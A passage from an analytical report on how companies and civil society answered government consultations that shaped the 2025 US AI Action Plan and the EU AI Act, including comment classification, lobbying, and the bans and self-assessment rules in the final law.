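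OSTP limited each respondent to one submission of at most fifteen pages, which made it harder to influence officials by overwhelming them with material. OpenAI used all fifteen pages. But OSTP also required respondents to include a statement letting the government reuse their text in the plan "without attribution", so it could adopt a company's or a citizen's proposal without disclosing the source.

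### Sorting ten thousand comments

The government published 10,068 responses in April, according to NITRD's official comment page, *Comments Received in Response to* (2025). It had removed duplicates and submissions it considered non-responsive, but did not say how many. Carvão and colleagues discarded 485 of the published responses and sorted the others into 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and 9,318 from "civil society". People who write to the government about AI are not a random sample of Americans, though Carvão and colleagues call the comments "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI".

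A language model did most of the sorting. The researchers told it to identify the sender of each comment, choose one of the three groups, and pick a primary and a secondary "worldview" from a list of six. The worldviews were "Accelerationist" (which sees regulation as an obstacle), "Safety Advocate" (which worries about catastrophic risks), responsible AI, open AI, public interest AI and national security. The model then had to justify its choices and mark each comment "keep" or "discard".

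The researchers first compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models agreed on the sender's group about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85%. The researchers chose Gemini because it cost much less. They gave it extra rules for ambiguous cases and later corrected a few mistakes by hand.

Two models can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is limited evidence that the labels are right. Imbue had people answer the same questions about the 2023 comments as its model did, but Carvão and colleagues report no such test. The 99% figure is also easy to reach, since a model that assigned every comment to civil society without reading it would have matched the final labels 97% of the time.

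The filter removed comments that were "unserious, off-topic, or too vague". In the paper's two examples, one person wanted data centres in Utah, and another wrote that AI "has no place in the future of America" and called it a scam. Carvão and colleagues explain that they were not judging these views and dropped them only because they offered nothing constructive or actionable. That is reasonable for a study of policy proposals, but a study of what the public thinks should count the second comment, because it expresses a preference that the government not promote AI.

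The six worldviews did not cover this opinion either. Another 463 civil society comments stayed in the study without a valid second worldview. Carvão and colleagues describe them as deeply sceptical. Many called AI training theft, feared job losses or dismissed the technology as hype, and some wanted to halt its development. These comments and the 485 discarded ones make up about 9% of the total. Carvão and colleagues do not report how many of the discarded comments opposed AI, so the number of outright objections is unknown.

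OSTP's wording may also have affected the labels. The researchers told the model that "maintain global dominance" was a typical accelerationist phrase and that talk of a global AI race belonged under national security. OSTP had asked all commenters how to maintain American dominance, so a university that repeated this aim before asking for research money could have received either label. However, the researchers also told the model to consider underlying priorities and not rely on key phrases.

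### Who counted as civil society

Carvão and colleagues told the model to classify every trade association as civil society, whatever industry it represented, along with large companies outside technology such as JPMorgan Chase, Boeing and PepsiCo. The category therefore includes the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, which describes itself in its submission as "a trade association of leading internet businesses" (Hedger, 2025). It also includes the civil rights groups that disagreed with these associations and thousands of private citizens.

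The study does not distinguish publishers and record labels from others in the same group. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, told OSTP that AI developers were training on its members' work without permission. In the study, this complaint adds to the gap between industry and civil society, though much of the dispute is between two industries. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reports that 400 entertainment celebrities also submitted comments. They also had a commercial interest in copyright.

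A separate analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives a better idea of the business share. The IAPP counted 755 comments from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals. Carvão and colleagues counted 265 comments from technology companies, which is less than 3% of the total but roughly 35% of those from organisations. The comparison is rough because the two teams sorted the comments separately. Including trade associations, banks and publishers would raise the business share further, perhaps to nearly half, as NTIA saw in its two consultations. Readers could check this because Carvão and colleagues published their data with a tag for trade groups.

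Carvão and colleagues base their account of what each side wanted mainly on 45 submissions that they read closely. Technology companies, venture capital firms and trade associations sent 31 of these, other large companies sent 3, and universities, think tanks, professional bodies and advocacy groups sent 11. None came from private individuals, who sent more than 90% of all comments. Their claim that civil society wants bias audits and legal redress therefore describes the views of a few organisations with policy staff. Many individuals may have cared more about copyright.

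The IAPP reports that "nearly all" of the individuals who commented raised copyright. This claim needs caution because the IAPP concentrated on the organisations and gives no method for it. In NTIA's 2023 consultation, where an employee read every comment, the share was 47%. Both analyses, however, found that unlicensed training was a prominent complaint.

The IAPP found that organisations broadly wanted AI education, data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and business, all of which appear in the plan. They also commonly asked for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, which the plan left out. Omitting guardrails went against some of the government's own supporters, since many organisations that agreed with the administration's focus on innovation also saw some need for them.

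OSTP had listed intellectual property, data privacy and regulation among its topics. These issues were thus sidelined after people had answered, not before.

### The race with China

The word "China" appears in neither the president's order nor OSTP's request. But Just Security, an online law and policy journal, compared submissions from companies, think tanks and advocacy groups and found concern about China's progress in nearly every one. The government had described its goal only as dominance, and companies may have been the ones who named China as the rival.

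Officials were already talking about China elsewhere, however. Two days before the deadline, Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that the administration had made clear that beating China was a major priority. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently alarmed government and business by releasing a capable model that anyone could download. On the day OSTP published its request, Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called the release "a Sputnik moment" in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opened by comparing the AI race to the space race. Americans have compared surprises from rivals to Sputnik for decades, so the match is weak evidence that the firm influenced the plan.

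OpenAI linked almost all its requests to China. In the company's submission, Lehane (2025) opened by quoting the president's order and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the US by 2030. Lehane argued that state AI laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He also argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted material whatever the law, so if American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

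Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before it was well known. Lehane largely confirmed this for OpenAI, saying that its proposals came from, or updated, an "Economic Blueprint" it had already published. This supports the prediction that firms fit their reasons to events and to the government in office.

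OpenAI had changed its requests as well as its reasons. In 2023 it was considering some required risk assessments. In 2025 it proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership with the government that would protect participating companies from some state laws. OpenAI may have changed its mind about regulation, but it may also have asked for more because this administration was more likely to grant it. If so, a later success would be poor evidence of power, as Bachrach and Baratz warned.

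Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz gave the race a different emphasis. According to Carvão and colleagues, Meta presented open models as the foundation of American leadership and complained that differing state laws were becoming unworkable. IBM also wanted openness, but talked more about trust. It favoured rules aimed at the riskiest uses of AI, and voluntary impact assessments over mandatory outside audits. Andreessen Horowitz argued on behalf of start-ups, or "Little Tech". It wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI, for example to commit fraud, rather than regulate how engineers build models. The firm called its proposals a "competitiveness agenda" in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025).

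Carvão and colleagues report the direction of these arguments more reliably than their exact wording. They quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one advanced model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic (2025) wrote "significantly harm". They also attribute the phrase "voluntary—rather than compulsory" standards to both the software company ServiceNow and Johnson & Johnson. Either the two companies worked from a common draft or the researchers misattributed the phrase.

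Anthropic accepted the aim too, and praised OSTP's effort to strengthen American "dominance and leadership". But it used national security to argue for more government involvement. It expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or 2027, and wanted the government to be able to test whether such systems could help make weapons. It said developers "should be required" to test for critical risks if there was evidence of them. Anthropic had asked for mandatory testing more directly in 2023.

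Respondents cited the AI race with China to justify opposite requests. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips and limits on exporting some model weights, to keep both away from China. Meta opposed controls on open weights, arguing that they would weaken the US and help China. The AI Alliance (2025), which promotes open-source AI, also opposed them, citing American companies' competitiveness. OpenAI wanted strict controls on China but easier sales to friendly countries. Each company's position suited its business. For example, Meta gives its weights away, while Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells access to its models.

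In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri rejects the three assumptions behind it: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation enough to matter, and that getting ahead makes a country safer. The paper cites evidence that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that fast, a few months gained by dropping a safety rule will not give a country a lasting advantage.

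A supporter of deregulation could reply that a narrow gap makes every month more valuable. That depends on whether being first brings a permanent benefit, such as control of global standards, as the White House expected. Abiri also argues that companies and politicians use the race strategically, because companies dislike accountability and politicians like simple stories. The claim about companies fits OpenAI's reuse of old proposals, but it fits Anthropic less well, since Anthropic used the race to ask for tests of its own products.

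### Five requests and the July plan

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. The table compares five requests with the plan's text, taken from AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Request | Who asked | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Business Roundtable | No preemption. Agencies should limit AI funding to states whose rules might make it less effective, and the communications regulator should look for conflicts with its own powers |
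| Protection of fair use for AI training | OpenAI, Google | Nothing on copyright |
| Export controls | Anthropic (tighter), OpenAI (strict for China, looser for friendly countries), Meta (none on open weights) | Stricter enforcement on chips, new controls on parts for chipmaking equipment, and promotion of American AI exports to allies |
| More energy for AI | Anthropic (50 extra gigawatts by 2027), OpenAI, Google, Business Roundtable | Faster permits, federal land and a stronger grid, but no target in gigawatts |
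| Mandatory testing | Anthropic, if evidence showed critical risks | Government evaluations in partnership with developers, with no duty to take part |

OSTP had not listed state laws as a topic, but many companies raised them anyway, and the White House acted on the subject. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state laws requires an act of Congress, and the IAPP judged that the administration went as far as it could without one. But the comments are only one possible source of the policy. In May 2025, after the comment deadline and before the plan was released, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The White House supported the moratorium, which later failed. The plan also says that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

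The plan does not mention copyright, but the developers had a partial success when President Trump defended a flexible approach to fair use in the speech announcing it. OpenAI had also asked the government to watch copyright lawsuits and intervene where "pro-innovation principles are at risk", but the plan does not include this proposal.

Some smaller proposals match the plan more closely. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, had suggested an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center" for security threats, and the White House adopted one under that name. OpenAI had suggested using "categorical exclusions" to exempt AI infrastructure from some environmental reviews, and the plan includes these for data centres. OpenAI had also wanted the government to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and the plan uses nearly the same words. Anthropic had proposed giving every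 government worker an AI assistant, and the White House told agencies to give all employees who could benefit access to advanced language models.

None of these matches is conclusive. Other industries already had information-sharing centres, and the administration was already loosening environmental rules. But a shared political outlook explains four fairly specific resemblances less well than it would explain a general enthusiasm for AI. The resemblances suggest that some companies' written answers influenced the plan's details, though this can't be confirmed from the plan itself because the government was allowed to reuse submitted text without attribution.

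Companies' own accounts are not much help in judging their influence on the plan. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. One of its examples is an instruction to the White House budget office to address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles". Those words come from Anthropic's submission and do not appear in the plan, which gives the budget office more specific tasks. A company that wants to seem influential, or to stay on good terms with the government, may overestimate how much a document reflects its views.

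Anthropic also stated its disappointments. It wanted developers to publish information about their safety testing, and it wanted states to remain free to pass their own laws if the federal government failed to act. It had asked OSTP to control NVIDIA's H20 chip, and it objected to the administration's recent decision to allow exports of the chip to China.

### The order came before the comments

Most of the plan's direction was public before anyone could comment. The president had set the goal of dominance on 23 January, and OSTP added the concern about burdens on business two weeks later. The firms that liked this direction then said so in their comments, and the White House published praise for the finished plan from the chip designer Arm, the software company Box and the Business Roundtable. One would expect all of this if an elected government had simply chosen a policy that suited these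 firms.

Parts of the plan are also hard to explain as favours to industry. The White House told agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". The IAPP found that few organisations had made such bias a priority, and the requirement gave AI companies a new condition to meet. The plan also includes research on AI's effects on employment and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. NTIA had recommended neither in 2024, under a president more favourable to regulation. Their inclusion counts against the prediction that individuals' worries are left out, although the case of copyright fits it well.

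In their comments, the companies all accepted the goal of American dominance but asked for different policies to achieve it, and they got some of what they asked for. The comments can't show whether firms helped choose that goal. That would take evidence from before 23 January, such as memos to the presidential campaign or records of meetings during the presidential transition.

After the plan's release in July, a briefing by the law firm Skadden, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), advised businesses to watch for further requests for information, which would give them "an opportunity to influence the details" of the new policies. OSTP (2025) issued one such request in September, asking which federal regulations hindered AI.

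## The EU's 2020 White Paper consultation and the AI Act

The European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI led directly to a binding law, unlike any of the American consultations described so far. The Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out options before a draft law, and took comments on it from 19 February to 14 June 2020, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In April 2021 it proposed the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate, amended the proposal and adopted it in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for uses it classes as "high-risk", and places few requirements on most others.

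### Companies in the expert group

In June 2018, well before it wrote any consultation questions, the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (European Commission, 2018) described them as representatives of academia, business and civil society. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* reported that 500 people had applied and that the chosen members included people from Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch, BMW, AXA and Santander. Some members later left and the Commission replaced them. The responsible commissioner's *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022) gave the final membership as 23 people from industry, 17 from academia, 6 from civil society and 4 from public bodies.

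Companies therefore had an official, public role before the Commission drafted its questionnaire. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as human oversight and technical robustness. The Commission based the White Paper's requirements for high-risk AI on these guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *New EU AI strategy puts remote biometric identification in high risk category*. The questionnaire asked people to rate six requirements: good training data, record-keeping, information about the system, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and clear liability and safety rules. Most of these resemble something in the guidelines, but none corresponds to the guidelines' requirement on the well-being of society and the environment.

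Schyns (2023) argues in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* that industry's influence in the expert group went beyond the seats it held. The report, written for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, found that nine of the expert group's academic and civil society members had funding ties to large technology companies. The group also included Andrea Renda, whose chair at the College of Europe bore Google's name, and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who joined a short-lived Google advisory council while he was a member. Both said they saw no conflict of interest. In EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association that belonged to the group, called the group "very diverse".

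Google's representative reportedly proposed copying a phrase from the company's own ethics guidelines into the EU's recommendations, though Schyns does not report whether the group agreed. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later welcomed how much the EU guidelines had in common with Google's principles. The similarity might mean Google influenced the group, or that both used the language common in AI ethics at the time.

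One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained of "ethics-washing" because the group's text no longer contained "red lines", the uses of AI it would never accept. But in its policy recommendations of June 2019, the group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of citizens, in which a government rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour. It also suggested that the EU consider new rules on biometric recognition and autonomous weapons, as Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* reported. This counts against the idea that industry kept bans out of the questionnaire through the expert group, because nearly half the members came from industry and the group still recommended a ban that the Commission did not go on to ask about.

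### A temporary ban leaves the draft

In January 2020 journalists obtained an early draft of the White Paper in which the Commission considered a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places. Press reports of the ban's proposed length ranged from two to five years. Later that month, according to Biometric Update's *EU no longer considering facial recognition ban in public spaces*, a newer draft dropped the idea and called instead for "clear criteria" on whom such systems should identify. According to IAPP's *Europe aims to take global lead with strategies on AI, data*, the published paper warned of risks to fundamental rights but did not propose a ban.

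A few days before the White Paper was published, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, said "let's pause and figure out" whether any circumstances justified facial recognition (Reich, *EU Commission Embraces Remote Facial Recognition?*).

Without a dated letter or meeting record, no one can say who brought about this change. Companies that sell facial recognition had a reason to want the ban removed, and so did national governments, which later sought exceptions in the AI Act for their police. The Commission still offered a temporary ban as one of the answers in its questionnaire.

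### What the form assumed

The German Banking Industry Committee's *Consultation on the European White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply on behalf of about 1,700 banks, reproduces the consultation's questions and most of their preset answer options. The questionnaire's three parts covered promoting AI, regulating it, and adapting the rules on safety and liability.

In the first part, the Commission asked respondents to rate the importance of various actions from 1 to 5, including "Promoting the adoption of AI by the public sector". The lowest rating was "not important at all", so respondents who thought an action would do harm could not say so on the scale. EDRi, the digital rights network, called these questions biased towards market and industrial policy in its guide for individuals, *Public consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020). The French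 aerospace company Thales had the opposite complaint, that the consultation put more emphasis "on concerns than on opportunities". Both had a point, since the first part took the benefits of AI for granted and the second began with a list of its dangers.

The most consequential question was about the scope of any new law. The Commission asked people who wanted new rules whether they agreed that compulsory requirements "should be limited to high-risk applications". They could answer "Yes", "No", "Other" or "No opinion". EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the White Paper generally counted an application as high-risk only if it met two conditions. It had to belong to a high-risk sector, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the use itself had to be risky. Software that landlords use to screen tenants would probably have been exempt from the requirements,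 even if it treated people badly, because housing was not among the sectors.

According to EDRi's guide, the form then asked respondents who answered "Yes" to this limit how to define high risk. Those who chose "Other" could write up to 500 characters, and those who chose "No" got no follow-up question. Respondents could thus reject the limit but had little room to propose another principle, such as requiring every developer to show that a system works and is needed before selling it. They could upload a longer paper at the end, which suited organisations with staff to write one.

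The Commission built the same limit into a later question, "What is the best way to ensure that AI is trustworthy, secure" and in line with European values. It offered these answers, besides "Other" and "No opinion":

- The developer assesses its own high-risk application before selling it.
- An outside body assesses the application before sale.
- Public authorities watch high-risk products once they are on the market.
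- Checks before sale and enforcement afterwards are combined.

For AI that was not high-risk, the Commission asked only about a voluntary label.

Not all firms wanted the rules limited to high-risk applications. The German banks used the consultation's "Other" box to argue that low-risk applications should meet minimum standards too. Banks mostly buy AI or adapt it for their own use, so they may gain from rules that bind their suppliers.

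### Asking for a ban

The Commission asked directly about one possible ban. Its question on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, offered answers ranging from no new rules to a permanent ban. The Commission's figures show how respondents divided:

- 28% said such systems "should never be allowed in publicly accessible spaces".
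- 29.2% wanted no use in these places until the EU had a specific guideline or law.
- 15% would allow it only in certain cases or under certain conditions.
- 4.5% wanted other special requirements.
- 6.2% wanted no further rules.

More than half therefore favoured a permanent or temporary stop. Among citizens, 55.4% chose the permanent ban. Some of them may have followed EDRi's guide, which strongly recommended that answer. Businesses were more likely to have no opinion (30.2%) or to accept the technology under conditions (23.7%).

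The Commission did not ask which other uses the EU should ban. It did provide a box for naming the application that was "most concerning ('high-risk')", which EDRi used to call for bans in its own reply, *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). EDRi's guide listed five candidates: biometric mass surveillance, predictive policing, the analysis of people's emotions and identity traits, AI that decides who receives essential public services, and autonomous lethal weapons. EDRi considered these uses beyond risk. Access Now, another digital rights group, made its case outside the form in a position paper, *Submission to the Consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020), which has a section on bans.

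A count of the fixed answers alone would have missed most of these requests. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also analyses 6,667 free-text answers and 408 position papers. Schyns points out that the Centre for European Policy Studies, the think tank that led this work, employed Renda and took money from the large technology companies.

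### Who answered

The Commission counted 1,215 replies: 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society organisations (including trade unions), 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities, and 72 from others. Business sent 29% of all replies and about 44% of those that did not come from individuals. The second figure is close to its share of the organisations in NTIA's two consultations.

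Among respondents, 42.5% agreed with limiting new requirements to high-risk applications and 30.6% did not. Smaller companies supported the limit by 51% to 21%, and large companies also clearly favoured it. More civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it.

At least 74 of the 408 position papers, from every type of respondent, described the definition of high risk as unclear or in need of improvement. Some respondents wanted more than two levels of risk, and at least six recommended a German scheme with five. Large companies, business associations and the campaign group EDRi criticised the sector-based test for high risk. The Commission then dropped that test, reasoning that a harmless document system might be used in a court and a dangerous system in a sector that wasn't listed. The comments probably contributed to this change, but because companies and campaigners agreed,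 it is weak evidence of which of them had more influence.

Respondents disagreed about whether to ban remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Of the 34 business papers that mentioned it, only one supported a ban. Overall, at least 19 papers did, almost half of them from non-governmental organisations. These figures are minimums for each group, because the analysts could only record what a paper mentioned.

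### How far business differed from everyone else

In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) compared what different groups wanted, using replies to the 2020 consultation on the White Paper rather than the later, smaller ones on the draft Act. They left out private citizens, replies from outside the EU and 460 replies that did not identify the sender. That left a sample of 505, about 40% of it from businesses and business associations.

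They used respondents' answers on 1-to-5 scales, so they did not have to interpret any text. For each respondent, they averaged six answers about dangers, such as discrimination or threats to safety, into a score for concern, and the ratings of the six proposed requirements into a score for strictness.

For concern, businesses scored 3.92, academic institutions 4.39 and non-governmental organisations 4.60. For strictness, their scores were 4.18, 4.54 and 4.72 respectively. The gaps were statistically significant, but even the average business considered the requirements important. Technology companies seemed less worried than other businesses, though the evidence was weak, and they wanted rules about as strict. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

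The strictness scores are some evidence that firms did not oppose all regulation, but they measure only opinions about six requirements the Commission had already chosen. They do not cover how many systems should have to meet those requirements or who should check compliance. A company could rate all six a 5 and still want to certify its own compliance and have the requirements apply to very few products. Business and its critics disagreed mainly about those other questions, so a comparison based on the six ratings makes them look closer than they were.

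### Lobbying for self-assessment

According to Schyns, Google, Microsoft and Meta told the Commission in private meetings that their corporate principles showed they could carry out "robust self-assessment" of high-risk systems. Schyns draws on minutes, emails and company papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and on its interviews with about a dozen people who worked on the Act.

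The campaign group says its purpose is to expose corporate influence, and it chose which documents to stress. It quotes the documents and reproduces parts of several, so readers can check some of its claims. Google and Meta did not respond to the group's questions, and Microsoft said it was unable to respond.

The companies got much of what they wanted on compliance checks. Under the 2021 proposal, developers of most high-risk systems that were not part of an already regulated product could check their own compliance. In the consultation, where respondents could choose more than one answer, 28% had supported outside assessment, 21% self-assessment, and 62% a combination of checks before and after sale. The Commission argued that the industry was young and innovative, that few people yet had the expertise to audit AI, and that authorities could still inspect products later. EU product law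 also already let many manufacturers certify themselves, so lobbying was not the only possible reason for the Commission's choice.

The documents do not show that companies put self-assessment into the questionnaire. Schyns gives no dates for the meetings about it, and the report's dated documents come from April 2021 or later, more than a year after the questions appeared. The documents are better evidence that companies lobbied over the draft law than that they influenced which questions were asked.

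### General-purpose models

The 2020 questionnaire assumed that regulation would focus on high-risk uses, and this became a reason to leave "general-purpose" systems out of the Commission's 2021 proposal. Such systems, which include large language models, have no single use. A customer might use one to write birthday cards or to rank job applicants. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission explained that it saw no need to define these systems "as only high-risk use is regulated".

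In 2022 the French government, then chairing the Council, proposed some duties for developers of general-purpose AI systems, and companies objected. In a July 2022 paper, Google told the Commission that these systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the Act's rules would be difficult or impossible for them to meet. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, the Council's next chair, that the Act did not need a section on general-purpose systems. Both companies wanted responsibility to fall on whoever adapted a model for a risky purpose. The US government made a similar argument in an unpublished paper that September.

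Smaller companies had reason to disagree, since they would often be the ones adapting the models. BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft created, circulated a letter against the proposed rules. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Schyns that large companies had asked some of the alliance's members to sign and that the alliance advised them not to. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed the letter. It said that it forms its positions with its member associations and that the rules would also cover many European start-ups.

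In December 2022 the Council postponed the decision by asking the Commission to study the matter and set rules later. Schyns saw this as a victory and, in February 2023, called strict obligations "highly unlikely". By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and members of the European Parliament later demanded rules for the models behind such products. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's figures in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

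The final Act nevertheless includes a section on duties for general-purpose models, which the companies had argued against having at all. All developers of these models must document them, with some exceptions for open-source models, and developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce serious risks. The companies kept lobbying over the details, and CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* describes complaints about their access to the drafting of a code for complying with these duties.

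### Bans that nobody had asked about

The Commission began to add bans itself. More than 60 non-governmental organisations had sent it an open letter calling for red lines, and an official had said of facial recognition that "nothing is excluded", Biometric Update reported in *European Commission hasn't completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban*. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned certain manipulative systems, social scoring by public authorities and some live biometric identification by police. The Commission rejected a complete ban on biometric identification in public places because police might need it during a terrorist threat. It also rejected a ban on predictive policing because it expected rules on transparency, accuracy and human oversight to deal with the problem.

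Parliament went further in September 2022, when the liberal Renew group joined the Socialists and Greens in supporting a ban on facial recognition in public crowds, giving the idea a majority (Biometric Update, *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*). The text Parliament adopted the next year prohibited all live and most retrospective biometric identification in public spaces, which EDRi welcomed in a statement in EUbusiness. In the final negotiations, Parliament considered accepting limited police use in return for concessions elsewhere (Biometric Update, *UN rights chief remote biometric surveillance of protests brings unacceptable risks*). The Act allows some police use.

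The table follows the five requests EDRi made in 2020. The prohibitions in its last column also appear in the European Commission's *Relazione feedback consultazione Commissione UE su pratiche vietate* (2025), which came from a later consultation on applying the Act.

| Use that EDRi wanted banned | Commission's 2021 proposal | Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric mass surveillance | Ban on live identification by police in public, with exceptions | Similar ban with exceptions, and a ban on untargeted scraping of facial images |
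| Predictive policing | High-risk | Ban on predicting that a person will offend from profiling or personality alone |
| Analysis of emotions and identity traits | Mostly a duty to inform people | Bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, and on inferring certain sensitive traits from biometric data, with exceptions |
| Deciding who receives essential public services | High-risk | High-risk |
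| Autonomous lethal weapons | Outside the law's scope | Outside the law's scope |

EDRi got part of what it wanted on three of the five, although the Commission's form had asked about only one of them.

MEPs did this while hearing more from business than from anyone else. Schyns counted 1,012 meetings about AI that MEPs had recorded by mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them, and academics, think tanks and civil society together for about a quarter. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18. The count is incomplete because most MEPs were not required to report their meetings, and some who were had not done so. Even so, it shows that access to MEPs is a poor measure of lobbying success. Civil society representatives told Schyns that they found a more receptive audience in Parliament than in the Council, where governments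 negotiate in private.

### What a parliament can put back

The European Commission's omissions mattered less than NTIA's decision to leave job losses out of its questions and recommendations. The Commission's questionnaire led to a draft that MEPs and governments could amend, while no legislature had to vote on NTIA's recommendations. Campaigners who had fit their requests into a 500-character box had three more years to repeat them to people who could change the text. ChatGPT was also released in that period, making general-purpose models hard to ignore whatever the Commission had asked in 2020.

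The White Paper's basic structure proved harder to change. The Act still reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems, and five of the six requirements in the questionnaire became duties for the developers of those systems. The exception was liability. Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems still assess their own compliance. An MEP could propose a new ban in a single amendment, but replacing the division by risk would have meant rewriting most of the law.

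## The EU consultations on applying the AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but a bank reading it could not always tell whether the law covered its software. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to "infer" how to produce outputs, and it bans manipulation that causes "significant harm", without saying exactly what counts as either. The Act left the Commission to explain such terms in guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can finally settle what the Act means, but companies and national authorities will probably rely on them until the Court rules.

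The Commission consulted on the first guidelines, which covered the definition of AI and the Act's bans, from 13 November to 11 December 2024. Its questionnaire can still be read in replies that respondents published themselves, such as *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group. In 2020 the Commission had asked how far a new law should reach, but this time it told respondents that the legal concepts were "already set out in the AI Act" and asked for practical examples and points to clarify.

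### How clarification invites exemptions

Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park and then asks residents which vehicles the ban should clarify. A company that rents out electric scooters will write to argue that scooters are not vehicles. A parent who wants a quiet park thinks the ban obviously covers scooters and sees no reason to write. The town may receive ten letters in favour of exemptions and none against, even if most residents like the ban as it is.

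Requests for clarification are still sensible, since a vague ban can deter harmless activities and lead officials to treat similar cases differently. But these requests suit people who want to know what they may do, and those are often the people the law restricts.

The Commission asked respondents to select the elements of the ban on manipulation that required "further clarification". Respondents chose the techniques themselves 204 times and "significant harm" 193 times, while only 28 chose "none of the above". Many wanted confirmation that targeted marketing was lawful. When the Commission asked which systems needed clarification, AFME (2024), a trade association for banks and other financial firms, asked for an exemption. It listed credit scoring, marketing and the monitoring of financial crime, among others, and said that these activities "should be out of scope of the prohibition" because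 financial regulation already covered them. This argument is weak, since a regulated lender can still manipulate its customers.

Critics of AI could make their case here too, because the Commission also asked for examples of systems that met every condition of the ban. Respondents suggested deepfake scams and social media algorithms that exploit cognitive biases. The Commission asked no equivalent question about the definition of AI.

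### Who answered 88 questions

The Commission called the consultation "targeted", though it invited the general public as well as businesses, public authorities, academics, trade unions and civil society. Respondents had four weeks to answer the questionnaire, which was only in English. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), the think tank that had led the analysis of the 2020 consultation replies, also analysed the replies to this one. Its *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) covers 88 questions, 21 of them about the respondents.

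Of nearly 400 replies, 47.2% came from industry: 15.1% from providers of AI systems, 11.2% from organisations that use them and 20.9% from other industry bodies. Civil society organisations sent 14.1%, academics 10.7% and public authorities 8.1%. Just under 20% of respondents in 2024 were acting in a personal capacity, whereas individuals had sent a third of the replies in 2020. Only 5.74% described themselves as citizens, but some individuals presumably chose "academia" or "others" as their category.

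CEPS described industry and technical respondents as heavily over-represented and warned that the replies might not fully reflect what matters to the people AI affects most. CEPS had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, since its corporate members include large technology companies. But it often reports what "many" respondents wanted from the definition without saying how many were firms, so readers cannot easily correct for the imbalance.

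The ratings of the definition are also ambiguous, because a low score could mean that a respondent found a term clear or that they did not want it clarified. Respondents scored each of the definition's seven elements from 1 to 10 according to how much it needed clarifying. For autonomy, 205 gave a score of 8 or more, which CEPS took as a strong consensus that clarification was crucial. ECNL gave autonomy a 1 because it feared that a narrower definition would help companies escape the law, and it urged the Commission not to define the term further.

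### A bank's formula and a rights group's objection

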